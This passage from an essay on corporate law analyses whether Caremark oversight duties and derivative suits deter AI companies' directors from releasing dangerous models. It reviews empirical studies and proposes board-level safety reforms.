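Profits from the release could reduce the damages further. Courts and scholars have long suggested a "net-loss" rule, under which directors who let a company break the law for profit owe only the amount by which the company's losses exceed its gains. If an illegal release earned $300 million and led to $250 million in fines and legal costs, the directors would owe nothing. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, considers the rule bad policy because it protects directors who acted in bad faith. Its defenders reply that without it, stockholders would keep the illegal profits and also collect damages. Shapira mentions law professor Cynthia Williams's proposal to put the damages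 into a fund for the people who were hurt. This would prevent stockholders from collecting twice, but it would not make directors responsible for the full harm.

Arlen (2023), in *How Directors’ Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark Are Evolving*, traces the problem to the 1996 Caremark decision, which she thinks largely failed. Chancellor Allen assumed that directors acting in good faith would set up effective systems to catch misconduct. But corporate crime is often profitable, and directors who learn about it have to stop it, so those who want to maximize profit have a reason not to find out. Arlen argues that courts should require directors to obtain regular reports on serious suspected violations and to oversee the investigations, even when this costs the company money.

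Arlen sees signs that Delaware is moving in this direction. The AmerisourceBergen subsidiary that sold cancer drugs in syringes brought in only a small part of the group's revenue. She thinks the court demanded closer oversight mainly because patients could die, not because the subsidiary was critical to the business. If other judges agreed, Alphabet's directors would find it harder to treat a dangerous model as a minor product. But Arlen's proposal concerns violations of the law, so it would not cover a release that is dangerous but legal. Damages would also still be tied to the company's loss.

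### Recalls and workplace injuries

Researchers have tested deterrence by studying how companies behaved after the law changed. Between 1989 and 2015, about half the US states adopted "universal demand" laws, which require stockholders to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit themselves. Boards usually refuse. In *The Boeing Lesson*, Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024) found that companies incorporated in those states became almost 30 percent less likely to recall a product, even after allowing for changes in product quality. When these companies did announce recalls, they waited about 50 percent longer, the researchers wrote in *Sue me if you can* (The Conversation).

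The drop in recalls under the universal demand laws is at best suggestive evidence that the threat of a suit makes managers quicker to recall dangerous products, and so might make an AI company quicker to withdraw a model. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found that the laws had no meaningful effect on derivative litigation between 1996 and 2015. If the number of suits did not fall, fewer suits can hardly explain the drop in recalls. Managers may have felt safer anyway, or something else may have changed in those states.

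*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) avoids this problem by using a different legal change, the Delaware Supreme Court's 2009 ruling that officers owe the same duties as directors. It compares injury rates at workplaces owned by Delaware corporations with those at similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. In the two years after the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 percent relative to the others. The fall was larger where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, so the duties were new to all of them. It was also larger where those executives were paid well relative to the chief executive, which the researchers took as a sign of power.

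One would expect that pattern if the new duty caused the improvement, although two years of data from around the financial crisis are limited evidence. The pattern suggests that liability may improve safety more when it falls on the executives who run the work than when it falls on outside directors. A chief executive or head of safety at an AI company is in a similar position to those executives.

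Injuries at work are common, however, so managers can soon see whether their precautions are working. An AI company could release ten dangerous models without an accident and conclude that its process was sound. There are also too few large AI developers for a comparable statistical study of their releases.

### Effects short of payment

Shapira (2021), in *A New Caremark Era*, argues that counting payments misses most of corporate law's deterrent effect, because directors try to avoid being sued at all. After *Marchand*, law firms sent their clients many memos telling boards to put compliance on the agenda and keep proper records of the discussion. A suit also brings stress and embarrassment that insurance doesn't cover, and can make internal documents public. Black and colleagues likewise concluded that an outside director who does the job badly has more to fear from lost time, aggravation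 and a damaged reputation than from direct financial loss.

Publicity may matter a lot at an AI company, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an accident was bad luck or the result of overruling the safety team. Shapira points out in his 2025 article that court opinions can help them judge by describing internal documents and comparing a company with its competitors. In the opioid cases, judges noted that other distributors had been much better at reporting suspicious orders. An opinion that described how a rival had held back a similar model could hurt a director more than a settlement her insurer paid.

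Settlements can also change how a company works. Facebook's settlement requires stronger privacy oversight and better whistleblower protection, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

It is harder to show that boards in general changed their practice after *Marchand*. Shapira writes that they now focus on compliance more than ever and document it meticulously, but he gives no figures. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) analyzed every Delaware decision on oversight and found that a seemingly stricter standard had changed boardroom practice even though courts rarely impose liability. If so, the duty deters partly because directors overestimate their risk of liability, and the effect could fade as their lawyers take account of the recent dismissals.

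Boeing's board did change, and its new safety committee met often, but a door plug still came off one of the company's planes in 2024. The committee may have prevented other accidents, so this one does not show that it was useless, but how often it met is weak evidence that the planes became safer.

Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* that fear of liability may lead directors to take excessive precautions, even though their actual risk is small. He thinks the 1996 *Caremark* decision was wrong from the outset. He especially opposes extending the oversight duty to environmental and social risks that no law covers, because directors would then feel safe only if they followed "best practices" written by outside experts.

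His argument applies equally to AI dangers that no law covers. A board afraid of being sued might hold back a useful model for months over a weak objection, and good candidates might refuse to serve on it. But the mismatch between the company's losses and the public's weakens his case. Directors who consider only the company's losses from an accident will take too little care when outsiders would bear most of the harm. Some exaggerated fear of liability could bring them closer to the right amount of care.

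### How fear of suits can hide warnings

A written objection is among the best evidence a stockholder suing the board can have. A company can protect itself by fixing the danger or, usually more cheaply, by making sure nobody writes "do not release". For example, a manager could ask the safety team to raise its concerns in person or to call them "open questions". No public evidence shows how often this happens at AI companies.

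Research on companies' public statements gives some indirect support for the worry that fear of lawsuits keeps people quiet. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed significantly more after universal demand laws made derivative suits harder to file. But Donelson and colleagues found no such effect on voluntary disclosure, and what companies tell investors differs from what their engineers write to each other.

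Courts give directors a reason to keep fuller records by holding it against them when minutes don't mention an issue and, according to Shapira, when passages are blacked out. But that does little to stop a manager from having a blunt memo softened before the board sees it.

A company could also tell safety staff to send their objections to its lawyers, and might then claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential the communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The privilege would not cover the test results, and a court might reject the claim if the memo was about engineering rather than law. The greater danger is that a lawyer will edit out the sentence the directors most need to read. Safety staff may still need legal advice, particularly on whether a release would break the law, as in version D. They can get that advice separately, and their original memo should still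 go to the board unedited.

Boards may also learn to produce good records without using them. The law firm Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* concludes from the dismissal of the second Boeing suit that a good-faith oversight system with strong records is a powerful defense. Courts sometimes recognize that a committee does little real oversight. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), stockholders sued the directors of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, whose audit committee had not acted on years of auditors' warnings about dealings with related parties. Stanford Law School explains that the court refused to treat the mere trappings of oversight as a safe harbor. Stockholders would find it much harder to win against a committee that met every month, heard a polished presentation and never delayed a model.

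Fear of lawsuits can even discourage safety improvements. Boeing's board created its safety committee after the second 737 MAX crash, and the court took this as a sign that the board had not been monitoring safety before. Shapira warns that directors may now hesitate to make such changes, or may offer regulators more money in place of reforms, since stockholders would bear the cost. Directors of an AI company might also hesitate after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Judges could reduce the problem by giving less weight to improvements made after an incident as evidence of earlier failures. US evidence rules already bar plaintiffs in injury trials from using later repairs to prove negligence.

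### Four changes and what each would do

Several reforms would help a safety team without waiting for a lawsuit:

| Reform | What it would change | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the board | Directors hear an objection even if executives want to withhold it | Staff are afraid to use it |
| Written reasons for overruling the team | Someone has to answer the objection before the release | The reasons become a standard form |
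| Independent audit | Directors get a second opinion on disputed tests | Executives choose and pay the auditor |
| Pay tied to safety | Executives lose money if a release goes badly wrong | Managers hide incidents to protect their pay |

Direct access matters most in version A, where the memo stops with the executives. It is easy to provide, but if nobody uses the channel, directors can't tell whether staff have no objections or are not raising them. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, suggests treating evidence that a monitoring system may be malfunctioning, such as alerts that stay unexpectedly steady, as a warning in itself. A board that had overseen a dozen releases without receiving an objection could ask safety staff, without their managers present, whether they had ever held one back. Matera also notes that companies now use AI to filter internal complaints. If an AI developer did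 this, its directors should read serious objections in the original, since the filtering model could drop one.

Requiring written reasons would help most in version C, where the directors read the memo and do nothing. The executive who wanted to release the model would have to sign a response to the team's specific points, and the team could attach a reply. This would create evidence for plaintiffs, so some lawyers would oppose it. But it would also give careful directors their best defense, as the minutes in version B do. Stanford Law School recommends tamper-proof records for AI systems that modify themselves. A similar log of release decisions would show which test results the executive had seen before signing.

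An independent audit would help most when the company's own experts disagree. The auditor could rerun the disputed test and check whether the objections in the safety team's files match those the board received. The board should choose the auditor and read the full report, because an auditor who depends on the chief executive for next year's contract has a reason to soften the findings.

Only tying pay to safety would directly change what executives and directors gain from a launch. In the calculation above, the director expected to gain $100,000 and lose $30,000. If she also had $140,000 of deferred pay that she would forfeit after a serious incident, a 50 percent chance of losing it would add $70,000 to her expected loss, making it equal to her expected gain. The company would not have to prove bad faith to withhold the money. It could also base the forfeiture on harm to the public, even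 if the company lost nothing, which would address the mismatch in derivative suits.

But a bonus for having few reported incidents or objections would reward managers for keeping their staff quiet. The board would do better to base bonuses on the independent auditor's findings, and to take away more pay for an incident that executives concealed than for one they reported.

Legislators could also make it easier to sue over safety. Hoffmann and colleagues propose letting stockholders in states with universal demand laws sue over consumer safety without first asking a board with a conflict of interest to act. Texas could make a similar exception to its 3 percent rule, which would let SpaceX's smaller stockholders sue over a dangerous release of Grok.
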